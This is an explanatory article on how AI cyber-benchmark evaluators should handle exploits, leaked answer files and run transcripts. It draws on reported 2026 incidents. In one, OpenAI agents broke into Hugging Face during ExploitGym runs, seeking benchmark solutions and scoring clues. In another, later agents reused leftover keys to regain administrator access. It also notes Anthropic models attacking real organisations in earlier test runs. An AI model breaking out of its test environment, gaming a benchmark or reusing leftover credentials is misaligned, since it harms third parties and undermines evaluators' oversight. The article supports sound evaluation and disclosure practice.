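If an evaluator sends the photo viewer exploit to the viewer's foreign maker to get the flaw fixed, the disclosure exemption should cover the technical explanation. It is less clear whether the exemption covers sending the same material to a foreign laboratory to compare scores, because nobody there is responsible for the repair. An agent built specifically to write exploits might also count as a product for creating intrusion software, though a general-purpose model is harder to classify that way. In the summer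 of 2026, the US government separately placed controls on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 themselves.

### What was stored at Hugging Face?

Stored test materials became a target in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during their ExploitGym runs. The public evidence that they stole the benchmark's answers is less definite than early reports suggested, and Hugging Face has changed its account as the investigation has gone on.

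Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and some credentials. According to its later technical account, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, the only customer material the agents accessed was "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". By 3 August the account's wording was weaker. The version quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) refers to five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions.

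Dubach dates the change to 30 July in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and notes that Hugging Face doesn't claim every file was a verified answer key. On the same day, Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. The agents used an outside service in the attack that an unknown third party had set up and labelled CyberGym.

OpenAI's technical report identifies two of the files that the agents downloaded, one of 16 megabytes and the other of 731 megabytes. Both were private CyberGym material, unlike CyberGym's main dataset, from Wang and colleagues, which is a 236-gigabyte public download. It isn't clear from their sizes what the two files contained. CyberGym's tasks require only an input that triggers a flaw, so even a complete set of answers might not include an exploit.

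No complete set of ExploitGym exploits exists, so the agents can't have found one. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the creators' estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible even with mitigations off. With mitigations on, the share would probably be higher. The tasks drawn from Google's kernelCTF programme do have full exploits, but those were already public.

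Some of the files may still have contained exploits that earlier agents or other users had written, but this is unclear from the published descriptions. METR found that the agents were mainly looking for clues to the scoring, so evaluators need to protect their scoring programs and logs as well as their exploits.

A benchmark's creators also have little control over other people's copies. The larger of the private files, for example, came from a user's account. A team can delete every exploit on its own machines and still not know what others have saved while running the same tests.

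### Delete the exploit or keep the record?

Leftover attack material can help the next attacker, including the next agent in a test. On 19 July, agents based on another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Deleting such material protects the evaluator's systems and keeps later scores valid, because an agent shouldn't get credit for using an exploit it didn't write.

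Deleting the original doesn't help once a copy exists elsewhere. The agents encrypted the smaller CyberGym file and put it in a public dataset on Hugging Face, so erasing the original would have left that copy online.

Keeping records also helps uncover attacks that might otherwise go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only because it still had the records of 141,006 earlier test runs. Six of those runs involved attacks on real organisations, according to Anthropic.

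Saved files also helped OpenAI connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Responders preserved what the agents had left in an account on another service before removing it from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in. This was one of the clues that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

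An evaluator could keep only one locked copy of each exploit, for as long as somebody needs to check the result or test the patch. OpenAI similarly restricted the research model behind most of the attack. It disabled the model, encrypted it, moved it to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using.

Transcripts are harder to handle because the commands that serve as evidence may also contain the exploit. Someone checking whether an agent left its test environment mainly needs the commands, the network traffic and the times, and cutting out commands to remove the exploit could also remove signs of cheating. Anthropic has dealt with this by promising to publish one lightly redacted transcript and holding back the others to protect the victims, while planning to let METR see them all.

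The least settled question is how long to keep the records. Ninety days would be too short for logs, though it may be a sensible time to wait for a patch. The attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't disclose it until September. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have destroyed the evidence months before anyone looked for it.
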